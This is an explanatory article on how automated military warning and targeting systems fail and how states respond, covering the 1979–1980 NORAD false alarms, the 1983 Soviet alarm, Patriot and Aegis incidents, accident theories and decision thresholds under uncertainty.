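# How states and militaries respond when automated military decision systems fail

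## What these systems do, how they fail and what a response can consist of

An automated military decision system detects, classifies or recommends with little human input, and so shapes or triggers a military decision. Armed forces use such systems to warn of missile attack, identify aircraft and propose targets, mostly because the data arrive too fast or in too great a volume for people to work through alone. Some use artificial intelligence (AI), while many older ones apply rules that engineers wrote in advance, and these fail too. People have had to ask what part a machine played in errors ranging from the American missile-warning alerts of 1979 and 1980 to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

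### Three families of system

A missile early warning system watches for launches and estimates how many missiles are coming. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980), describes the American system of the time, which did not use AI. Infrared satellites picked up the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Computers analysed the data, much of it at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, and sent the results to command posts, where officers decided what they meant. An intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine would have taken less.

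Automated air defence operates on a shorter timescale. Kelsey Atherton's *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, published by Brookings, uses the American Patriot as its example. The Patriot's radar detects and identifies an object, a computer in the control station plans the interception, and an operator approves the shot or, in automatic mode, has the chance to stop it. The missile then flies to a predicted meeting point and uses its own radar for the final approach. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

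A decision support system is software that sorts information and proposes targets or actions, while a person formally decides. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a worked example. An analyst asks for targets in an area. The software merges intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The target then prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already on station. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a military lawyer weigh this strike against letting the target escape.

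Unlike the older air defences, AI-enabled targeting is trained on data rather than programmed with rules, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Nobody can reliably predict how it will behave in conditions unlike those in the training data.

### From sensor to action

In all three families, information takes roughly the same path. A sensor registers something, a computer processes the signal, a screen or a message displays the result, a person judges it, and somebody acts. An error can enter at any stage, and it then carries through to the later ones.

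Sensors can respond to the wrong thing. The American satellites compared each heat source with the stored signatures of Soviet missiles, but other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar. Processing can also corrupt a good signal. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) traces the miss to a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not rush to release it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

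The display stage deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In June 1980 the sensors detected no missiles and the analysis was sound, but a faulty circuit inserted false reports of missiles into the outgoing messages. Display failures in decision-support software can be harder to notice, because the screen doesn't show what was left out. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the software presents a single best target and drops the competing hypotheses before the commander sees them. This differs from automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, because in that case the commander sees the alternatives but discounts them. Telling commanders to think harder does little to prevent the triage trap, since they can't weigh options they were never shown.

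Human judgement can then fail for lack of context. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a wider picture of the airspace because it was waiting for communications equipment still in transit from the United States. The next stage is action, after which mistakes can no longer be reversed.

### False alarms and missed threats

A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist. The opposite error is a missed threat, and reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose a detector scores how closely each signal resembles a missile and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the detector catches more faint or unusual launches but also raises more alarms for harmless events that look similar. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

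Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem, and their counts show that the Americans leaned towards checking detections rather than dismissing them. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences over odd detections and changes to the sensors, and another 147 over detections that might have threatened North America. Four events went to the next level of assessment, and none was an attack.

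When real attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A classifier that caught all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile would have raised 41 false alarms, so more than four in five of its alarms would have been false. These error rates are invented, but the Patriot's real record was also poor. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among its 12 engagements.

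Better information lets a warning system avoid the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Missile warning relies on dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics should both detect an attack. Each sensor can then stay sensitive, since a harmless event that sets off an infrared satellite will seldom set off a radar as well. Waiting for both delays confirmation, because the radars detect a missile minutes after the satellites do.

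### Kinds of failure

A component can break. The June 1980 alerts were caused by a faulty chip worth 46 cents, according to 1985 testimony by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Working equipment can also receive the wrong data, as in November 1979, when simulated data entered NORAD's live computer system. For AI systems, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list outdated records, spoofed sensor readings, and training data that an adversary has poisoned. The distinction between a faulty component and bad data is less clear in a trained model, because the training data shapes the model itself.

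Misuse means running a system outside the conditions it was built and tested for. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston but may do badly on pictures of Germany or Russia. They worry most about chatbots that vendors offer as all-purpose assistants, because operators will use them for tasks that nobody has checked. The Patriots of 2003 were arguably misused too, because the army had set them up for heavy missile attack and then kept them running while many friendly aircraft were flying overhead.

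The last kind of failure is a misread display, and the most debated case is Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it descending, as if to attack. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed the crew rather than the system.

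The inquiry was right that Aegis supplied accurate data, and a human mistake made near a machine is not automatically a machine failure. But Ding argues that this defines failure too narrowly. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had pushed unsuccessfully for an indicator showing whether a target's altitude was rising or falling. Without it, controllers in combat had to compare successive readings in their heads or on scratch pads. According to a later reconstruction, Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a navy aircraft that was landing far away, without alerting anyone. If so, some of the crew read a correct altitude for the wrong plane. This is a good case against the display but a weaker defence of the crew, who still had accurate data on the airliner in front of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports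 that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced modified displays and psychological testing for operators, in effect blaming both the display and the crew.

### Four kinds of response

Modifying a display, one of Carlucci's two measures, is a technical fix, which changes hardware, software, data or sensors. Testing operators, the other, is a procedural response, which changes who checks, decides, reports or trains, and in what order. A political response is a message, apology, payment, law or agreement made by political authorities. A kinetic response uses physical force against the supposed attacker or the faulty system.

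These responses take very different amounts of time, and force is the fastest. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Two days after that shootdown, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt, and the strike is an unusual example of force used against the malfunctioning machine itself. At the nuclear level, the option for using force is launch under attack, which means firing missiles on warning, before the incoming weapons land. The whole decision has to be made within the incoming weapons' flight time, which is half an hour or less.

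Procedures can also work within minutes if they involve only a phone call or a comparison of two screens. New standing orders take longer to write but need no new equipment. After June 1980, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting crews. Retraining a force probably takes months at least.

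Political responses vary the most in how long they take. A leader can send a message within minutes or hours if a working channel exists. States tend to wait for facts before making an apology or a payment, and the Fogarty (1988) inquiry, quick by most standards, reported after 25 days. Laws and treaties commonly take years.

Technical fixes can start quickly but take years to complete. NORAD could switch to a standby computer on the day of the second June alert. But the Air Force began an upgrade to replace the computers in 1968 and in 1981 still had its completion scheduled for November of that year, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reports that a later set of five modernisation programmes had run for almost eight years without a single phase in operation. Because a technical fix can take a decade, militaries have to rely on procedures until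 it is ready.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

How far to trust those procedures depends on a long-running argument about accidents in organisations. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow calls a system interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. He calls it tightly coupled when trouble in one part spreads fast and leaves no time to think. He argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. His *Accidents, Normal* lists four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before. Operators would have easily handled any one of them on its own.

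Perrow's theory predicts that more training and more alarms will help less than hoped, and that extra safeguards may cause accidents by adding complexity. He advises abandoning systems that could kill on a large scale, shrinking them, or redesigning them with simpler and looser connections. He also argues that an organisation can hardly combine the central command and drilled responses needed for fast-moving trouble with the on-the-spot discretion needed for puzzling trouble. Hart and Goldwater encountered the same problem when they asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario a warning officer might face.

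High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations with good safety records in dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices that the theory's proponents credit for these records: leaders who put safety first, redundant channels, authority for the people closest to the problem, constant training, and learning from near misses. On this view, the right response to a false alarm is to drill the crews, add an independent check and study what happened, and the system can stay in use.

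The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against near-accidents in the record of American nuclear forces and, in *Limits of safety* (1995), sided mostly with Perrow. He found that redundant devices often hid common-cause failures, in which one fault corrupts several supposedly independent checks at once, and that the interests of the people involved got in the way of learning. The June 1980 alerts partly support each side. NORAD sent constant test messages as a safeguard to prove its lines were open, and the bad chip turned those messages into false reports of missiles. Yet officers at every command post recognised the data as false within minutes.

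Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This makes it loosely coupled, so it is poor evidence about tightly coupled systems. They also find Perrow too pessimistic, because he treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also remove hazards, separate components and simplify designs. NORAD made one such repair when it removed the field for the number of attacking missiles from its test message.

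Ding adds a cause of failure that both theories tend to overlook, which is how a system is developed in the years before it enters service. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. If the same is true of software, retraining a crew after an accident comes very late, and it is better to involve operators in the design.

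### How an AI failure can feed escalation

Accident theory is mostly about why systems fail, but in a crisis the other side's response also matters. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Arnold and Toner imagine a missile defence system that mistakes glare for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a strike.

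The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three routes to escalation. Accidental escalation can follow when one side uses AI in an offensive operation, or interferes with the other side's AI, and causes unforeseen failures. Inadvertent escalation occurs when an insecure, poorly trained or misapplied system gives leaders false information, and they take a step they would not otherwise have taken. Deliberate escalation can begin when a government discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems, even if the system has not malfunctioned. The government no longer knows whether its key forces will work or survive, and it may decide to move first if war looks close.

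Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it creates a new uncertainty about when it will fail. CSET recommends limiting AI to narrow questions that suit it and leaving judgements about an adversary's intentions to people.

Not everyone agrees that AI increases the danger overall. Horowitz (2026) points out that the escalation arguments rest on strongly negative assumptions, and that leaders who know the risks of AI might become more cautious about where they use algorithms in early warning or strike decisions. The evidence does not settle the question. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that the case that AI is destabilising had rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames. A separate Brookings analysis finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability that AI will set off a military crisis, so CSET's routes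 describe how escalation could happen without showing how often it would.

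## Checking whether an alarm is real

When a warning system reports a missile attack, somebody first has to find out whether any missiles are coming. In 1980 American officers did this largely by telephone, comparing the screens at four command posts and calling in more senior people if the threat still looked possible. Congressional inquiries and records declassified later document several of these checks almost minute by minute.

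### The three conferences

The four posts were NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. According to Hart and Goldwater, the infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for missiles launched from submarines, fed all four posts directly. The other radars fed only NORAD, which analysed their data and sent on the results. For a submarine attack, an officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD. For intercontinental missiles, the officer had the satellite data directly but depended on NORAD for the radar data.

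The duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference whenever data suggested a threat or were ambiguous. They had to decide whether the signal came from a missile and, if so, whether the missile threatened North America. Under dual phenomenology, they could check whether satellites and radars detected the missiles at the expected times. In a real attack, the satellites should detect the launches first. Pave Paws should pick up any submarine missiles within minutes, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, an older set of radars, should pick up the intercontinental missiles several minutes after launch. Another radar, PARCS, would track the intercontinental missiles only near the end of their flight.

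A signal that arrived out of order was therefore suspicious in itself. In June 1978 a computer error in the PARCS radar set off an alarm, and NORAD found the mistake within seven minutes. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the alert list for such calls. He noted in *Daily Report Item* (Odom 1978) that a real attack had been very unlikely from the beginning because the radar came near the end of the sequence.

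A display conference ended when the commander of NORAD decided whether the data as a whole showed a threat. If a threat looked possible, a threat assessment conference followed. It brought in people above the duty officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to work out the nature of the threat and order the first steps to help American forces survive it. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president and all other senior officials.

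Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference except in drills, and one drill did not go smoothly. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, describes an exercise called Ivory Item, in which President Jimmy Carter joined a call about a mock missile attack. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, recalled that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter did not know most of them.

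### What the conferences dealt with

Hart and Goldwater's totals break down by type of conference and by period:

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

GAO lists one more threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, which would make five, but this is probably a mistake. According to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers contained the alarm below that level. NORAD's chronology, in Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), lists only a display conference lasting about two minutes.

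The routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in 1980, and the senators did not explain why. None of these conferences dealt with false messages created inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD kept no records of such messages before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought they occurred two or three times a year. They caused the two most alarming episodes of the period, but officers had almost no information about them to learn from, compared with thousands of examples of odd sensor readings.

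Other official totals are far smaller because they use a stricter definition. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter there had been seven false alarms since 1960. In each case, NORAD's formal assessment was "no" confidence that an attack was under way.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false launch report. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described the call he received at four in the morning. One of three West Coast radars indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Strictly speaking, the Pentagon's duty officer should then have added Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to a further call. The officer held off because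 no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He also noted that the White House switchboard could have put the president on the line at once, but the president would have had only the same uncertain data, so faster communication would not have helped much.

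The March 1980 conference concerned four real submarine missiles, which Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands as part of their training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the range of possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Dual phenomenology is of limited use in such a case. A radar would have confirmed that the missile detected by the satellite was real, but officers would still have needed more tracking data to know where it was going.

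### 9 November 1979

In November 1979 NORAD's screens showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern matched an attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning also appeared at other command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. An officer in the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president aboard.

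Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, explained that a test attack scenario had entered the live warning display. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies because they had direct lines from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The conference judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment, possibly because the two counts start or stop at different moments.

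This was a common-cause failure, because the screens at different command posts drew on the same computer. An officer who called another post to ask what its screen showed would have heard about the same attack, so the screens' agreement was very weak evidence that the attack was real. A line from the sensors that bypassed that computer exposed the error.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) uses declassified records to show that NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation moved into the regular warning display. Nobody worked out how this happened. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced, and in March 1980 General James Hartinger was still unsure whether to blame a person, a computer or both. The records correct the popular story that somebody at NORAD loaded a war-games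 tape by mistake, which goes back to Pentagon briefings at the time. UPI (2019) tells a variant in which NORAD's systems treated a launch drill as a real attack.

There may well have been a test tape. The State Department told NATO allies that part of one had been transmitted by mistake, but denied that an operator was at fault. The records don't support the story that someone carelessly loaded the wrong tape. This matters when designing a check, because a crew can quickly ask whether a colleague has just started an exercise but cannot so easily rule out a fault that even the engineers don't understand. The sensor data settled whether the alarm was real without anyone having to understand the fault.

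In a well-known anecdote from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, an alarm nearly reaches the president before it is found to be false. Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then calls again to report 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute away from calling Carter when Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems have detected no launches. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June a little better, since the displays that night went from 200 missiles to 2,020. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so some details may have changed.

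### May and June 1980

The false alarms of 1980 began on 28 May. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's 7 June memo to Carter, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds that day, and at nearly the same time the display at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The officers took no alert action because the event was so brief, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

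At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers said they had no sign of a launch. NORAD's display received its data by a different route from the other posts' displays, so the false numbers never appeared on it, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts.

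Within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft as a precaution. SAC's display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles six minutes after the first false reading. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and the duty officer there opened a missile display conference. Soon afterwards the screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

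Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater's investigation three reasons why the command posts had recognised the data as false so quickly:

- The sensors had not detected any missiles.
- The numbers from NORAD did not follow the sequence that a real launch would produce.
- The command posts were receiving significantly different numbers from one another.

These observations are not equally reliable. The second and third would have been little use in November 1979, when the simulation showed a convincing attack at several posts. They help identify a fault that produces random digits, but an enemy trying to deceive the system would presumably send more plausible data. The first observation exposed the error on both occasions. Brown told Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false.

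Ending the alarm took much longer than diagnosing it. Roughly ten minutes into the display conference, the Pentagon's duty officer upgraded it to a threat assessment conference. According to the senators, he did this to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the upgrade set off precautions of its own, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. The officers seem to have had no simpler procedure for announcing that they had found a computer fault.

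On 6 June NORAD was running its equipment in the same configuration to find the cause when the error came back. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. A software trap that engineers had installed after the first incident failed to stop the false messages. The officers opened a display conference within two minutes this time and closed it about two minutes later, once NORAD had reported no confidence in the displays. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft.

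The second check went much faster than the first, for two plausible reasons. Officers had seen the same fault three days earlier, and they had a permanently open secure telephone line between the command centres, a measure that Brzezinski (1980) described in a fact sheet circulated on 5 June. The records do not show how much either contributed.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

The most famous false alarm of the Cold War happened at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war by dismissing his computer's warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, re-examines the evidence in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). He accepts that Petrov made the right call but doubts that it prevented a war.

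The satellites had been in formal service for only nine months when a computer algorithm, automated but not AI in the current sense, indicated that one of them had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it indicated several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Operators could also view the picture from the satellites' sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported to the next command centre that he considered the alarm false. An investigating commission reportedly concluded that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

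The picture and the alarm came from the same satellites, so the visual check was not dual phenomenology. It worked because the fault was in the processing, which people could bypass by looking at the picture. American officers had done something similar when they compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor feeds. If the satellites themselves had produced a misleading picture, the visual check might well have failed.

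Petrov also reasoned from context. By his account, a surprise American attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and the new system was known to be unreliable. These were sensible judgements, but the second helped only because the false alarm showed so few missiles. It would not have helped identify the false alarm of November 1979, when the display showed 1,400.

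The alarm had apparently already passed automatically up the chain to the General Staff's command post, which received such alarms fairly regularly. Podvig finds no evidence that officers there were ready to treat this one as real or considered acting on it. Contrary to the legend, he thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov.

Under Soviet procedure, the General Staff's duty officer would have validated a warning and then set up a conference call, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The leaders would then typically have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation. Explosions are far harder to misread than a signal on a screen, but waiting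 for them means absorbing the first strikes.

Podvig's conclusion is persuasive, but almost no Soviet documents on these accidents exist, so he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. With so few records, the lack of evidence that the General Staff took the alarm seriously is weaker support for his conclusion. His case is stronger where it rests on the command procedure, which did not require a quick response to a satellite alarm. The case would be weaker for Russia today if its forces now rely on launching on warning, an option that Russian doctrine has explicitly included since 2020.

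Test data also caused false alarms in the Soviet system. In January 1978 the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Data on the simulated attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 a computer processed an American missile trajectory stored for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm activated the retaliation procedure.

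### How much a second sensor proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack when a second sensor, using different physics, confirms the first sensor's alarm. It combines the probability of an attack before this check with how often the check comes out positive for real attacks and for false alarms. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true ones.

Suppose that 1 alarm in 100,000 is real. A second sensor confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and 0.1 per cent of false ones. The probability that a confirmed alarm is real is then:

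(0.00001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009

A confirmed alarm has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being real. Of ten million alarms, 100 are real, and the second sensor confirms 95 of them. It also confirms about 10,000 false alarms, because nearly all the alarms are false. A confirmed alarm is still almost certainly false, even though confirmation makes an attack nearly a thousand times more likely.

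If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single fault, such as simulated data in a shared computer, produces a false confirmation, the share of false alarms that pass the check rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. The probability of a real attack after confirmation then falls to about 0.09 per cent. Even a second sensor that never made a mistake of its own would leave that probability just under 0.1 per cent, because the shared fault causes most of the false confirmations. Engineers would do better to separate the two data paths than to buy a better second sensor.

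In a crisis, people have reason to take any alarm more seriously. If 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, confirmation by an independent sensor raises the probability of an attack to about 49 per cent. With the 1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, the probability is only about 8 per cent. This case is dangerous because leaders who wrongly assumed that their sensors were independent would think the odds of a real attack were roughly even, when they were closer to one in twelve.

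An attack is also less likely to be real if a second sensor detects nothing. With the original numbers, the probability falls to about 1 in 2 million in ordinary times and 1 in 20,000 in a crisis. The American officers in 1979 and 1980 were closer to this situation, since their computer showed an attack but their sensors did not. A sensor's failure to detect missiles is evidence only after they should have come into its view.

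### Brown's "human safeguards"

Brown consistently concluded that people should be trusted more than the computers. After the November alarm, he told Carter that the episode was reassuring overall because human judgement could override computer mistakes. By 7 June 1980, after three false warnings in two weeks, he called the situation "very serious" and wrote that his confidence in the computer system had weakened further. He still thought the human safeguards had worked well.

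In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested to Carter on 13 June how to answer questions about the incidents. The suggested answer was that the Defense Department had made "human safeguards" an integral part of the warning system, that these would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Brown wrote to Carter again in July that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert, and that they had to keep trusting the human element. He added that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin.

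Hart and Goldwater largely agreed with Brown. They wrote that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked in the sense that people had correctly evaluated the false information the electronics produced. GAO judged the incidents more serious the following year, writing that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

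The two conclusions are compatible, because a government can have a serious international crisis without coming close to launching missiles. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to Carter within days of the November alarm, so political trouble was a real possibility. But GAO made its remark in passing, in a report about computer management, and did not explain how the crisis would have developed. The senators have better evidence on the narrower question of whether officers nearly mistook the June data for an attack.

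Brown's claim of "no chance" is stronger than that evidence supports. In the November and June alarms, the people who caught the error used good judgement, but they also had working sensors that contradicted the display. These incidents are much weaker evidence of what the same officers would have done if the sensors had wrongly agreed with the computer, or, as Scott Sagan later objected, if the fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political confrontation.

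The opposite risk is that officers who have dismissed every previous alarm will dismiss a real one. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent this. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after the officers had identified the June data as false. They asked, but could not answer, whether the same officers could have coped with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data.

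## Acting while the alarm is still in doubt

Commanders often have to act before anyone has finished checking an alarm. On 3 June 1980, US Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft two minutes into an incident that took half an hour to resolve, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to reach its target.

*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives the American timetable for responding to a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, before he became a leading critic of American nuclear procedures. Satellites detect the launch after about a minute. By the fourth minute, the warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat. Advisers brief the president around the ninth minute, and ground radars, the second kind of sensor, pick up the missiles between the tenth and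 the fifteenth. The president has to choose a response by about the seventeenth minute. That leaves seven or eight minutes to deliberate, and the radars may report only near the end of that time. Missiles launched from submarines would arrive in half the time.

### The choices

Somebody facing an unconfirmed alarm can wait, take protective steps, fire at the supposed attacker or disable the system that raised the alarm.

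| Choice | Reversible? | What an adversary would see |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and keep checking | Yes, until the time for acting runs out | Nothing |
| Take protective steps, such as starting bomber engines | Yes, usually within minutes or hours | Possibly aircraft moving or taking off, which can look like preparation for an attack |
| Fire at the supposed threat | No | An attack |
| Disable the suspect system | Yes, if the crew switches it off or changes to a standby; no, if somebody destroys it | Usually nothing, or a gap in the defences if a radar goes silent |

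Planners recognised early how much reversibility matters. In a study from around 1960, described by the National Security Archive (2019), officials noted that the air force could recall bombers but not missiles. They doubted that American doctrine would allow a missile launch based on a warning system alone.

### A rule for deciding

Let p be the probability that the threat is real. F is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M is the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

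p > F ÷ (F + M)

F and M each measure the loss compared with the right choice, so M excludes damage that would have happened anyway. Only their ratio matters. The figures below are invented, and their units differ between the two cases.

Starting bomber engines on a false alarm wastes some fuel and disturbs the crews' night, so let F be 1. Leaving the engines off during a real attack could mean losing the bombers on the ground, so let M be 10,000. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01 per cent, so a commander should start the engines even if 9,999 out of 10,000 such alarms are false.

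For launching missiles, let F be 1,000, because a launch on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. M is much smaller, because launching doesn't stop the warheads already on their way. It only lets a state use land-based missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, and its submarines could still retaliate later if it waited. If M is 50, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 1,050, or about 95 per cent.

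An adversary's reaction can greatly change the first result. Suppose Soviet officers can see the bombers preparing, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they respond in a way that leads to war. If war counts as a loss of 1,000,000 in the same units, this adds 100 to F. The threshold for starting engines rises from 0.01 per cent to 101 ÷ 10,101, or about 1 per cent. In a crisis where 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, an unchecked alarm would justify starting the engines under the first threshold but not under the second. A crisis raises p, but it also raises F because an adversary is more likely to misread an alert, so commanders can't assume that tension always favours acting sooner.

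The size of this effect is unknown, but the danger is plausible. Around 1978, State Department analysts reported that up to 70 per cent of Soviet intercontinental missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes from their normal posture. During the 1973 Middle East war, American officials raised the worldwide alert level while President Richard Nixon slept. Blair was on duty in Montana, where his crew took out their launch keys and waited for an order. He writes that Soviet forces were also going on high alert, but he doesn't establish that either side was reacting to the other's alert. The war could explain both alerts.

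### The bomber crews of June 1980

In early June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack. When a faulty chip produced false reports of missiles on 3 June, the crews started their engines. They soon shut the engines down but stayed aboard, and returned to barracks only after the Pentagon ended its conference. The crews started their engines again on 6 June.

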